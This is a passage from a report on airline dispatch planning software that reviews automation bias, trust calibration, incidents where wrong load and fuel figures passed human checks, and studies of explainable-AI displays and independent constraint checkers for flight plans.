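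Experience does not stop people from relying too much on automation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. When the pilots later described their decisions, Mosier and colleagues found that some "remembered" seeing other signs of trouble that had not been there. Similarly, a dispatcher asked what they checked before accepting a bad route could give a sincere but mistaken answer.

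Making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this correlation was found afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. These results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that legal responsibility makes dispatchers check carefully.

A second person may not help either. In another experiment, Skitka had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. Telling students they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission.

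Skitka's result is only weak evidence against the FAA's case for joint responsibility. In the experiment, the second student had 75 multiplication problems to solve and looked at the same screen as the first, while a captain and a dispatcher have different training and often different information. The experiment is more like their situation when the captain and dispatcher both rely on the same predicted delay.

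The students could also check more easily than a dispatcher often can, because the correct answer was always on the screen. A dispatcher with 30 flights has to decide which ones need attention and will naturally rely on alerts, so errors of omission may be the greater danger. Smith and colleagues considered an alert for when controllers significantly changed a flight's route, which might have helped the flight that ended up circling near Miami. They warned that dispatchers could come to depend on the alert and miss any change its designers had not anticipated.

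### Misuse, disuse and trust

People can also rely on automation too little. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls the neglect of helpful automation "disuse" and overreliance "misuse". Automation bias is one cause of misuse. The paper uses "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a task without considering how it will affect the people involved.

False alarms are a common reason people stop using automation, and even an accurate alarm can produce many of them. Suppose 1 flight plan in 1,000 has a serious fuel problem, and a program flags 99 percent of those plans and 1 percent of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 plans, it will flag 99 bad ones and 999 good ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms will be real. A dispatcher who starts dismissing the alarms after seeing so many false ones is being reasonable, but will eventually dismiss a real one.

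Distrust has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. Some of the pilots who planned without suggestions in the Ohio State experiment chose a route that took 8 minutes longer. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. A dispatcher who recalculates every suggestion has less time for other flights. But distrust can also add some safety, as it did for the dispatchers in Kang and Hansen's study who loaded extra fuel.

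Lee and See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that designers should aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do, rather than simply more trust. (A forecast is calibrated in a different sense if events to which it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time.) Trust has to match capability in particular situations as well as on average. If a delay forecast is excellent on clear days and poor when storms are building, a dispatcher who trusts it moderately every day will trust it too little on clear days and too much when storms are building.

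According to Lee and See, people base their trust on how well a system has performed, how it works and what its designers intended it to do. When dispatchers can't see how a tool works, they have to rely more on its past performance, but they often don't find out how accurate its forecasts were.

Users may be able to learn where a tool fails without seeing inside it. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked people recruited online to approve or abort a probe's landing on Mars. Each of the two phases had 90 participants. The supposed AI adviser always judged the landing path correctly in the first phase, but in the second it was right only 60 percent of the time and failed under a condition participants did not know about. Participants who first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the entry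 angle made better judgements, were better at telling when the adviser would fail, and trusted it more appropriately.

This suggests showing dispatchers the weather and traffic before the suggested route. But the participants did not work in aviation, had no time limit and made only one decision at a time. The information they saw was also relevant to the adviser's errors, while a dispatcher's weather map may not be relevant to the tool's errors.

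Appropriate trust in an automated aid may not be enough to stop people from following its mistakes. The students in Skitka's first experiment estimated that about 82 percent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent, yet they followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong ones. An airline that surveys its dispatchers and finds them sceptical of a planning tool therefore can't conclude that they check its routes.

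### Intervening only by exception

One way to reduce the workload is to let the software handle routine flights and call in a person for the exceptions. In the 1990s, air traffic control planners proposed a similar arrangement, in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), asked four controllers, a dispatcher and a pilot to act out an incident under the proposed rules.

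In the incident, an aircraft loses its radio and altitude reporting just after it begins to climb, close to two crossing streams of traffic. The participants could not agree on its altitude or where it would go. One controller suggested asking the airline's dispatch office, which might be able to tell from engine data whether the aircraft was climbing. Another wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft, but others said that this would be "a mad scramble". Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre would flood the controllers with messages. If they took over only the nearest aircraft, the rest would still choose their own routes in the same airspace. They could not issue a useful warning because they did not know what the aircraft would do, and one of them eventually asked, "do we have to do anything?"

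Dekker and Woods concluded that a controller who must decide when to intervene is in a double bind. Early on, there is too little evidence to justify intervening, and the controller would have to restrict many aircraft because nobody knows which ones the problem will affect. Later, the evidence is better but there is less time to act. An automatic alarm does not remove the dilemma, because its designers must choose when it goes off, and that will typically be too early or too late. It is also hard to learn from experience, because when a controller steps in early and nothing happens, nobody knows whether the intervention was necessary.

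They also distinguish anomalies from exceptions. An anomaly is something unexpected in the traffic itself, while an exception is a situation that the people or machines in charge are not handling well. A storm across a planned route is an anomaly, but the dispatcher need not step in if the planning tool has already allowed for it. With an opaque tool, the dispatcher may be unable to tell whether it has.

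The study was exploratory, with six people working from still pictures of a radar screen and no time limit, but Dekker and Woods found the same dilemma in their other scenarios. The dilemma probably applies less to a dispatcher before departure, who can hold the aircraft at the gate and add fuel. After take-off, the fuel is fixed and the number of usable airports may shrink, so a dispatcher who waits for an alert faces much the same choice as the controllers.

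Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine keep reporting how hard the situation is for it to manage, and why, instead of giving a single alarm. A planning tool could show, for example, that the range of likely delays at Boston had widened from 5 minutes to 20 over the past hour.

### Wrong figures that passed human checks

Investigators have documented several flights on which people accepted wrong figures from ground software or its users. In the best-known British case, a Boeing 737 registered G-TAWG left Birmingham for Palma de Mallorca on 21 July 2020 with 187 passengers. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, AAIB (2021), found that newly upgraded software had checked in 38 women as children because they used or had been given the title "Miss", which meant a child in the country where the programmers worked, while "Ms" meant an adult. The software counted each woman as 35 kilograms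 instead of 69, and the aircraft's weight on the load sheet given to the crew was 1,244 kilograms too low.

The crew did compare the load sheet with the flight plan. The load sheet showed 1,606 kilograms less than the plan, and 65 children instead of 29. The captain thought the number of children was high but plausible, because passengers had been changing their trips at short notice before the airline's pandemic shutdown. This explanation was reasonable, and the crew accepted the load sheet. But the aircraft weighed about 66,130 kilograms, so the plan's estimate was only about 360 kilograms off.

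The airline had known about the fault for 11 days. Staff were correcting titles by hand, but not at weekends, and an automatic fix could not correct the titles of passengers who had already checked in. The flight was not in danger, because the crew had allowed for a tailwind and used slightly more thrust than the true weight required. No machine learning was involved. The AAIB called the cause "a simple flaw in the programming". It was a written rule that anyone could have understood if they had known to look for it.

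On 3 March 2014, Tigerair's operations centre sent a crew in Sydney a flight plan to Perth calculated for an aircraft with no passengers or cargo. The aircraft was to carry 177 passengers and about 15 tonnes of payload, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation, *Fuel flight planning error involving Airbus A320, VH-VNJ, at Sydney Airport*. The plan called for 12,296 kilograms of fuel, but the airline's rules required 15,343.

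The crew noticed the error only while preparing for the flight, with a night curfew approaching, so they had to produce a correct plan quickly. Getting a new plan meant a ten-minute walk each way to a printer, and the captain said that the pilot on call did not answer the phone. The two pilots worked out the fuel on the aircraft's computer and loaded 13,520 kilograms. They left out an extra amount that the airline required and departed about 1,800 kilograms short of its minimum. They landed with 1,914 kilograms, above the 30-minute legal reserve of 1,139.

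More automation might have prevented this error. Tigerair had introduced new planning software about seven months earlier, and many previously automatic steps had stopped working or become unreliable. Staff had to enter more data by hand, and nothing warned them of mistakes. The controller who made the plan had received only a few informal training sessions on the software. The airline found three similar errors that year, all of which crews had reported, so the count would not include any that crews missed.

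A more recent investigation, the ATSB's *Loadsheet error not communicated prior to 737 take-off* (2025), describes a warning that did not reach the pilots. On 1 December 2024, a Qantas employee entered an aircraft type that was too small for a flight from Canberra to Sydney, and the software automatically removed 51 passengers. Correcting the type did not restore them. Airport staff assumed that the load controllers would fix the problem. The load controllers doubted the data, but when the airport closed the flight, they took this as confirmation that the data was right. The weight on the load sheet was 4,291 kilograms too low. Somebody discovered the error before take-off, but calls to the pilots went unanswered, and a message passed through the gate never reached them. The bureau's director of transport safety, Stuart Godley, concluded that it was "not sufficient to rely on downstream controls".

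In January 2023, two Alaska Airlines 737s struck their tails on the runway in Seattle within minutes of each other. Flightradar24's *Two Alaska Airlines 737s suffer tail strikes within minutes of each other* attributes this to a bug in the take-off software that affected 30 flights and made some aircraft appear up to 20,000 pounds lighter than they were. AviationPros' *After Alaska Airlines Planes Bump Runway, a Scramble to ‘Pull the Plug'* reports that several other crews noticed the problem and told dispatch. One captain said the data was accurate 99.8 percent of the time. If so, a pilot would see an error about once in 500 flights and get little practice at spotting them.

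In all four cases, an independent figure, such as a passenger count or an earlier weight estimate, could have exposed the error. Even so, some people missed it or explained it away. A forecast of the queue at Boston often has no second figure to compare it with.

As of December 2026, investigators do not appear to have blamed a learned dispatch tool in any published accident or incident report. This is only mildly reassuring because few airlines have described using such tools, and their use is recent. Investigators also rarely examine a flight that merely burned too much fuel. If a forecast that underestimated a delay contributed to a diversion, investigators might well list only the storm and the traffic, unless the airline had kept the forecast and they knew to ask for it.

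## Explanations proposed for planning tools, and what tests of them show

A dispatcher who has no other figure to check a predicted queue against might still catch an error if the tool showed how it reached the prediction. An explanation is information given to the user about why a tool produced a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI have developed many kinds. They have tested whether people like these explanations far more often than whether the explanations help people catch bad advice. The tests in aviation have mostly involved air traffic controllers.

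### What a dispatcher needs from an explanation

A dispatcher reads an explanation to decide whether to release a flight on the suggested plan, so the explanation has to expose any fault. The tool may have used a wrong input, such as an arrival schedule from before a wave of cancellations. It may have left out something important, such as a runway closure announced an hour ago. Or the situation may be unlike anything in its training data, as in the first week after an airport changes its arrival routes. The dispatcher has a few minutes at most to notice any of these problems.

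Engineers and investigators need different explanations than dispatchers do. An engineer wants to know whether the model relies on sensible inputs across thousands of flights, and can spend a week finding out. An investigator has to reconstruct how the tool produced a particular forecast.

In *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025) distinguish technical explainability, which concerns the model, from operational explainability, which concerns what users need and when. They worked on an assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway at Alicante, Spain, and sorted its explanations by reading time. A controller should absorb the traffic overview in under 5 seconds, the reason for a change of order in under 10, and the data behind the change in under a minute.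 A log of all changes takes up to 5 minutes to read and appears only after the shift. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) makes a similar division. The software it describes lets instructors replay a program's decisions step by step, but that much detail would burden controllers during routine work.

The Alicante assistant is similar to the tool in the Boston example. A learned model predicts when each arriving aircraft will land, and a conventional optimiser then finds the order in which they would all finish using the runway soonest. The explanation controllers use most is a short phrase saying when an aircraft should use the runway. If the model's prediction is three minutes off, the time in the phrase will be too. A controller may notice the error because the radar shows that the aircraft is too far away to arrive by then, but a dispatcher cannot check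 a predicted queue this way.

### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. A well-known version uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a group's earnings among its members.

Suppose a model forecasts the arrival delay at Boston from wind and congestion. The baseline is its forecast when both have ordinary values.

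| Inputs set to today's values | Predicted delay |
|---|---|
| Neither (baseline) | 10 minutes |
| Wind only | 14 minutes |
| Congestion only | 18 minutes |
| Both | 30 minutes |

Today's forecast is 30 minutes, so the method has 20 minutes to divide. The result depends on which input changes first. If wind changes first, it adds 4 minutes and congestion then adds 16. If congestion changes first, it adds 8 minutes and wind then adds 12. The Shapley value of each input is its average over the two orders:

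wind = (4 + 12) ÷ 2 = 8 minutes

congestion = (16 + 8) ÷ 2 = 12 minutes

The baseline and the two shares add up to the forecast (10 + 8 + 12 = 30). Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so practical programs use shortcuts or estimates.

The dispatcher can now see what moved the forecast, but not whether the forecast is right. The two shares would be the same whether the flight ended up waiting 5 minutes or an hour. If the congestion figure still includes 15 flights that another airline cancelled this morning, the model uses the wrong count and the screen attributes 12 minutes to congestion. If the model has no input for runway closures, the list will not mention them. If today's wind is stronger than any in the training data, the two shares will still add up to 20 minutes.

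The shares are also easy to misread. A dispatcher who hears that congestion at Boston has returned to normal might subtract its 12-minute share and expect a delay of 18 minutes. The model would predict 14, because 8 minutes of today's delay arise only when strong wind and congestion occur together. The Shapley method splits those 8 minutes equally between the two inputs.

Attribution is more useful if the screen also shows each input's value and age, for example "44 arrivals an hour, as of 06:10". The dispatcher may know that the schedule has changed since then, and congestion's large share of the attribution is a reason to check that input first.

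A related method looks for inputs with unusual values. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports that this helped users understand large forecasting errors but did not affect their trust in the model or their view of its performance. It also suggests having a model give no prediction when an input is too far from normal. That would restore a useful feature of the old fuel formula in Kang and Hansen's study, which gave dispatchers a blank when there were too few similar flights.

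### Why not the other route?

A dispatcher who has already planned a route will probably want to know why the tool recommends another one. A contrastive explanation compares the two. This is straightforward with a conventional optimiser, because it can calculate the cost of the rejected route and show where it differs.

In the Boston example, the answer to "why not my route?" is that the dispatcher's route is 3 minutes quicker to fly but has a predicted wait of 14 minutes instead of 4. The program can also calculate how wrong the forecast would have to be to reverse the choice. If the 4-minute wait on the suggested route is correct, the dispatcher's route is better whenever its own wait is under 7 minutes. The dispatcher then only has to judge whether the wait is likely to exceed 7 minutes, which is easier than judging whether 14 is accurate. The answer still doesn't explain why the program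 predicted 14 minutes.

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024) applies the idea to dispatching passenger vehicles on the ground. Users could ask, for instance, why the program had not assigned a passenger to the vehicle on the upper left of the map. In a survey, they then reported whether the explanations were understandable, satisfying and complete, and whether they helped in assessing the program's reliability. The survey measured users' opinions, and a user can find an explanation satisfying even when the plan is poor.

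### Similar past flights and readable models

A tool can also support its forecast with past cases, such as the ten most similar arrivals at Boston, which might have waited between 3 and 22 minutes. The dispatcher may notice that all ten landed when both runways were open, or that even the closest match landed in half of today's traffic. These cases can show that the tool left out a factor or that today's conditions are unfamiliar, which a list of attributions would not show.

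But somebody has to define "similar". If the program matches flights by wind and time of day but ignores which runways were open, the examples may leave out the same factor as the forecast. Another problem is that explanations based on examples or rules often made users rely more on a model's predictions, including incorrect ones, according to the review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025).

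Developers can avoid the need for a separate explanation by using a model simple enough to read, such as Kang and Hansen's linear fuel model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) favours simpler models for advice to controllers, while accepting that they may predict less well than deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of calculation. The accuracy an airline would lose depends on the task. A queue at Boston results from hundreds of aircraft affecting one another, so a linear model might predict queues there less well than it predicts fuel use.

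A readable model also has to be short. The 2025 review cites an experiment with 100 participants in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. A dispatcher with five minutes per flight could not study a list of 60 adjustments, though an engineer could.

### Explanations that misstate the model's working

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. A readable model is its own explanation, so that explanation is always faithful, but one that developers add to an opaque model may not be.

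TAPAS, a European research project, built a tool that plans air traffic flow a day ahead. A deep neural network decides how long to hold each flight on the ground, adding at most 10 minutes at a time. Valle, Lema and colleagues report in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* that the developers trained a decision tree to imitate the network's decisions and took the explanations from the tree. When the tree and the network disagree, the user reads a justification for a decision the network would not have made.

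Small mismatches between the tree and the network add up over a plan. If the tree matches the network on 95 percent of decisions (an invented figure), a plan depends on 20 decisions, and the mismatches are independent, the chance that the tree matches all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent.

Even a tree that matches every decision may give the wrong reasons. The network might hold some flights because they belong to one airline, while the tree gives their morning departure as the reason. If that airline has only ever flown in the morning, past data cannot show which reason is right. When the airline adds an evening flight, the network will hold it and the tree will fail to predict the hold.

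Developers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input it cites and checking how the output changes. In the two-input example, returning congestion to its ordinary value should lower the forecast by 16 minutes. If the forecast barely changes, the explanation is wrong. Dispatchers don't have time for these tests, so someone has to run them before the tool reaches the operations centre.

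Written explanations from language models need particular care because they read so well. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether a language model's answers were correct. Some also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it produces while working towards an answer) or an explanation written afterwards. Both made participants more likely to accept answers as correct, including wrong ones. If an airline used a language model to explain why a route avoids congestion, the explanation could sound expert even if the language model had no access to the forecasting model's calculations.

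### Tests with air traffic controllers

The European project ARTIMATION tested explanations for conflict resolution, which means changing aircraft's paths so they do not come too close together. Its software was a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best, and alters and recombines them. This is a search method rather than a learned model, but a controller cannot follow its steps either.

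Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, describe three displays, which they first tried with nine controllers. The "black box" showed the proposed solution, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would cause a conflict. The storyboard showed the solution one step at a time, sometimes with a less efficient alternative, and what to do if the controller delayed.

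The project then ran a larger test with 11 experienced controllers, most of them instructors, and 10 students about to start work. Hurter, Degas and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. In each scenario, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for up to a minute, drew the solution they would use and answered questions.

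All 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also preferred it, while three preferred the heat map and one the storyboard. Both groups rated their own understanding lower with the explanations than with the black box. On a five-point scale, the experts' ratings were 4.0 with the black box, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard. The students' ratings were higher but fell in the same order.

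Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving out explanations when a controller has to decide quickly. They suggest that explanations could be more useful in training and in planning, which includes much of a dispatcher's work. The black box was also unusually easy to check because it displayed the smallest distance between the aircraft, which is what a controller needs to know.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) appears to report on the same 21 people, since the groups match in size, sex and age. The researchers compared only the heat map and the black box, and estimated mental workload from the brain's electrical activity. Workload was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), but the display accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in the workload measure. Most of the rest came from differences between individuals.

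They also report that the heat map made participants more willing to use the tool (p = 0.048). Hurter and colleagues, using the same two questions, report that participants found the black box significantly more acceptable (p = 0.033). If both results come from the same people's answers, those answers must have been analysed differently, and neither result is a firm basis for choosing a display. Lower workload is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that people have stopped checking the solution.

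Another European project, MAHALO, tested advice from learned models on 35 working controllers in two countries. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, describe advice shown at three levels of detail: a plain line, a diagram, and a diagram with text. The level of detail had no overall effect on how controllers responded. They responded more favourably when the suggested distance between aircraft was close to the one they personally preferred, and extra detail made it easier to judge how close the two were.

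Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that controllers do not need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing. But controllers need some way to know that it is, and a suggestion that matches a controller's habits may repeat the controller's mistakes. The study's other conclusion, that explanations are most valuable when the person and the system disagree, is more useful for dispatch. By this reasoning, every alert in Alaska's first year with Flyways called for an explanation, because it conflicted with a route the dispatcher had already chosen.

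TAPAS also tested its flow-planning tool with staff who were planning delays a day ahead, which probably makes this the closest of these aviation tests to dispatch. During a three-day exercise at realistic traffic levels, the staff found the explanations appropriate but too detailed for daily use. They preferred to see the effect of a solution, such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected. They already trusted an opaque European program that allocates delays, because it worked.

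A second TAPAS tool resolved conflicts between aircraft. Controllers tended to accept its solutions even when they disagreed with them, as long as the conflict was resolved. In some runs the tool acted on its own and then malfunctioned, and the controllers noticed every time and took over. This is the clearest evidence of detection in any of the controller studies, but it can't be attributed to explanations, because the tool had no separate component for producing them. Valle and colleagues had expected this result from well-trained controllers, and an unresolved conflict is also visible on the radar. The European Commission's CORDIS summary, *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, reports "impressive user acceptance", which measures how much users liked the software.

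Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed two operations rooms in Britain and talked with 12 controllers about the tools they already use, but did not test any explanations. The controllers had learned from experience and from one another where each tool was weak. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, and that controllers had to get good at weeding them out. Dispatchers could learn the same way, but more slowly, because they get less feedback on their plans.

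In a later study from the same research programme, controllers thought aloud as they watched two automated agents work in a simulated sector. One agent, Hawk, follows written rules, and the other, Falcon, optimises the plans of several aircraft together. The screen marked the aircraft that each agent had treated as relevant and showed Falcon's full plans. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) published preliminary findings in November in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*.

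The controllers did find faults this way. Hawk had marked one aircraft as a risk because it was catching up with another, and the controllers objected that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "basically nothing". They were also baffled that Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. Falcon was harder to follow because it showed so much at once. The study shows that experts can find faulty reasoning with such a display, but not how often they would miss it, because the researchers did not plant errors or count how many the controllers caught.

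A planning tool could use the same idea by listing the flights it predicts will be ahead in the queue at Boston. A dispatcher might recognise that one of them has been cancelled, which they could not tell from an explanation that only attributes 12 minutes to congestion.

| Study | Participants | What it measured | Scored detection of bad advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurter and colleagues | 11 experts, 10 students | Liking and self-rated understanding | No |
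| Cartocci and colleagues | Apparently the same 21 | Workload and willingness to use | No |
| Cocchioni and colleagues | 35 controllers | Acceptance, agreement and workload | No |
| Valle and colleagues | Spanish air traffic staff | Opinions and observed use | Malfunctions only |
| Procter and Rouncefield | 12 controllers | Trust in existing tools | No |
| Procter and colleagues | Controllers thinking aloud | Understanding and trust | No |

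### Better performance and more acceptance of wrong advice

Research outside air traffic control has measured detection more directly. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) found mixed evidence on whether explanations increase trust. They argue that the goal should instead be appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation can make people better at one of these and worse at the other.

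The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens electronics factory. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked workers to inspect 200 product images each for defects. All of them saw a quality score from an AI, and about half also saw a heat map of where the suspected defect was. The workers with the heat map overruled 96.9 percent of the wrong predictions, while the others overruled 86.4 percent. Those with the heat map took no longer over each image.

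The same researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays. Overall accuracy was again higher with heat maps, at 83.8 percent compared with 79.1 percent without. But radiologists with heat maps overruled only 50.8 percent of the wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 percent for those without. They did better overall because they followed correct predictions more often, 82.1 percent of the time instead of 72.4.

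Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them bad, and explanations affect dispatchers as they affected the radiologists. The dispatchers would accept about 92 more of the good suggestions and 3 or 4 more of the bad ones than they would without explanations. The airline would save fuel and might conclude that its dispatchers were checking suggestions better, even though they were catching fewer errors.

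A factory worker can compare the spot a heat map highlights with a picture of a faultless product, but a shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge even when the radiologist knows where to look. This difference may explain the results. If it does, explanations will help dispatchers most with claims they can check, such as a better wind, and least with predicted congestion.

Experiments with simulated military planning fit this idea. Participants choose which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission, and a program recommends one. They can assess the relevant factors themselves. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the program was right 75 percent of the time. Participants used its advice more accurately when they could see how it made its calculations, but information about its confidence did not help. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues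 found that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes studies in which greater transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones.

Transparency does not always help. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants had to pick out a particular ship, and transparency did not change how they searched or how accurate they were.

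The most recent general experiments are less encouraging about whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice, raising the rate from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The study warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

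Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI answers, but perhaps not when a persuasive written explanation comes with them. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on teaching decisions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, tutors went wrong 66 percent of the time and the public 75.5 percent. When the AI also gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer before seeing the AI's. When their first choice was right and the AI was wrong, people with no experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3 percent of the time if it came with a text explanation. Bar charts misled people with experience most often, at 59 percent. These last two figures are descriptive and were not statistically tested.

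The closest parallel to dispatch outside aviation is hospital shift planning. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a tool on nurses and shift planners. A learned model forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent, and a rule-based program then suggests changes to individual shifts. Each suggestion came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The planners generally liked the reasons, but the reasons did not significantly affect the planners' confidence or which suggestions they accepted.

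The wording of the explanations may be part of the problem. "Reduction of overstaffing" tells the planner what the change would improve, but the overstaffing is a forecast, and the planner gets no reason to believe it. "Avoids a ten-minute wait at Boston" also relies on a forecast, of the wait, without giving a reason to believe it.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested explanations of a learned planning tool on airline dispatchers. Such an experiment would need to deliberately include bad plans, some with an outdated input, some with a missing runway closure and some with traffic unlike anything in the training data. It would also need to count how many good plans the dispatchers rejected, since a dispatcher who rejected every plan would catch every error. If each dispatcher judged one bad plan, the researchers would need about 80 dispatchers in each group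 to have a good chance of detecting that explanations raised the share of bad plans caught from 60 to 80 percent. The largest of the controller studies had 35 participants.

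## Checking a plan without knowing the reasons for it

Most of the rules for a flight plan apply to the finished plan, so a dispatcher can check the plan against them without knowing the tool's reasons. Checking is also easier than planning. A program can confirm that a route to Boston avoids a closed area by checking a few dozen segments, far fewer than it would compare to find the cheapest route.

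Sometimes testing can replace understanding. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concerns neural networks that compress the large tables of advice behind a collision-avoidance system. The original table gives the correct advice for every situation it lists, so developers can run the network on all of them and store the right answer wherever the network gets it wrong. The combined system is then provably correct for every listed situation, even if nobody knows how the network works. No such table exists for forecasts, such as how long flights will have to wait at Boston next week. A dispatcher can therefore test the forecasts in a plan only statistically, but can check with near certainty whether the plan follows the rules.

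### A separate constraint checker

A constraint checker is separate software that tests a finished plan against written rules, whatever produced the plan. It calculates when and at what altitude the aircraft will fly each segment, and checks whether any segment crosses airspace that is closed at that time. It compares the planned altitude with the highest ground near the route, and can repeat this test for the lower altitude the aircraft could hold after an engine failure. It also compares the aircraft's weight with the limits for take-off, landing and cruising altitude. Finally, it adds up the required amounts of fuel and compares the total with the planned fuel load.

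A correctly written checker with accurate data will catch every breach of its rules, even on the twentieth flight of a shift, when a tired dispatcher might miss one. It cannot catch a danger that its rules don't cover. For example, a rule against flying through forecast storms would have allowed the poor eastern route in the Ohio State experiment, because the forecast showed the gap between the storms as clear.

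The checker also needs some independence from the planner. If both use the same list of closed airspace and the list omits a closure, the checker will miss the error. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, describes the same concern in nuclear plants, where a software fault can disable every copy of the program at once. The established defence is to use different designs, which for an airline could mean a checker from another supplier with its own data sources.

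A checker can also retest the plan after each change in flight. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a close equivalent for driverless vehicles. The framework checks whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget, whereas most safety checks on such vehicles cover only the next manoeuvre. Three small reroutes might each be harmless to an airliner but together use up the fuel it needs to reach its alternate airport, and a check of the whole remaining flight would detect this.

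### A plan that passes with too little fuel

Suppose a flight needs 8,000 kilograms of fuel for the trip, 1,200 to reach its alternate airport and 1,800 for its 45-minute reserve, for a total of 11,000. The plan calls for 11,300, so it passes the check. The learned forecast predicted no delay, but the aircraft has to circle for 30 minutes.

| Step | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Fuel in the plan | 11,300 |
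| Burned on the trip | 8,000 |
| Burned while circling for 30 minutes | 1,200 |
| Left at the destination | 2,100 |
| Needed to divert with the reserve intact | 3,000 |
| Shortfall | 900 |

If the flight diverts at that point, it will land with 900 kilograms of fuel, half its reserve. A crew watching the fuel would probably act sooner. The 300 spare kilograms allow seven and a half minutes of circling, after which the crew has to divert or start using fuel meant for the alternate and the reserve. Diverting early is expensive but safe, as long as the alternate can take the aircraft.

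The checker added its figures correctly but had no figure for the delay. US rules require the dispatcher to consider expected traffic delays, so a better checker would include a figure for them. But if that figure comes from the learned forecast, the checker tests only the arithmetic, not the forecast.

ATSB's *Fuel Mayday declaration involving Boeing 737-838, VH-VZO* (2023) describes a real flight with a similar problem, although its delay estimate came from published guidance and not a learned forecast. On 18 July 2022, a Qantas aircraft left Brisbane for Perth with all the required fuel, including enough to circle for 10 minutes, the longest delay given in the guidance for Perth. As the flight approached Perth, controllers assigned it a delay of about 16 minutes. The crew declared a fuel emergency, received priority and landed with 300 kilograms more fuel than the final reserve.

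During the investigation, another company recalculated the fuel for the flight with its own software and got 15,211 kilograms, compared with 15,190 in the Qantas plan. The agreement confirmed the planned fuel burn but did not address the delay. The aircraft had also burned an extra 600 to 700 kilograms, largely because it flew faster and lower than planned. At 40 kilograms a minute, that fuel would have been enough for the six extra minutes, so the delay estimate was only part of the cause.

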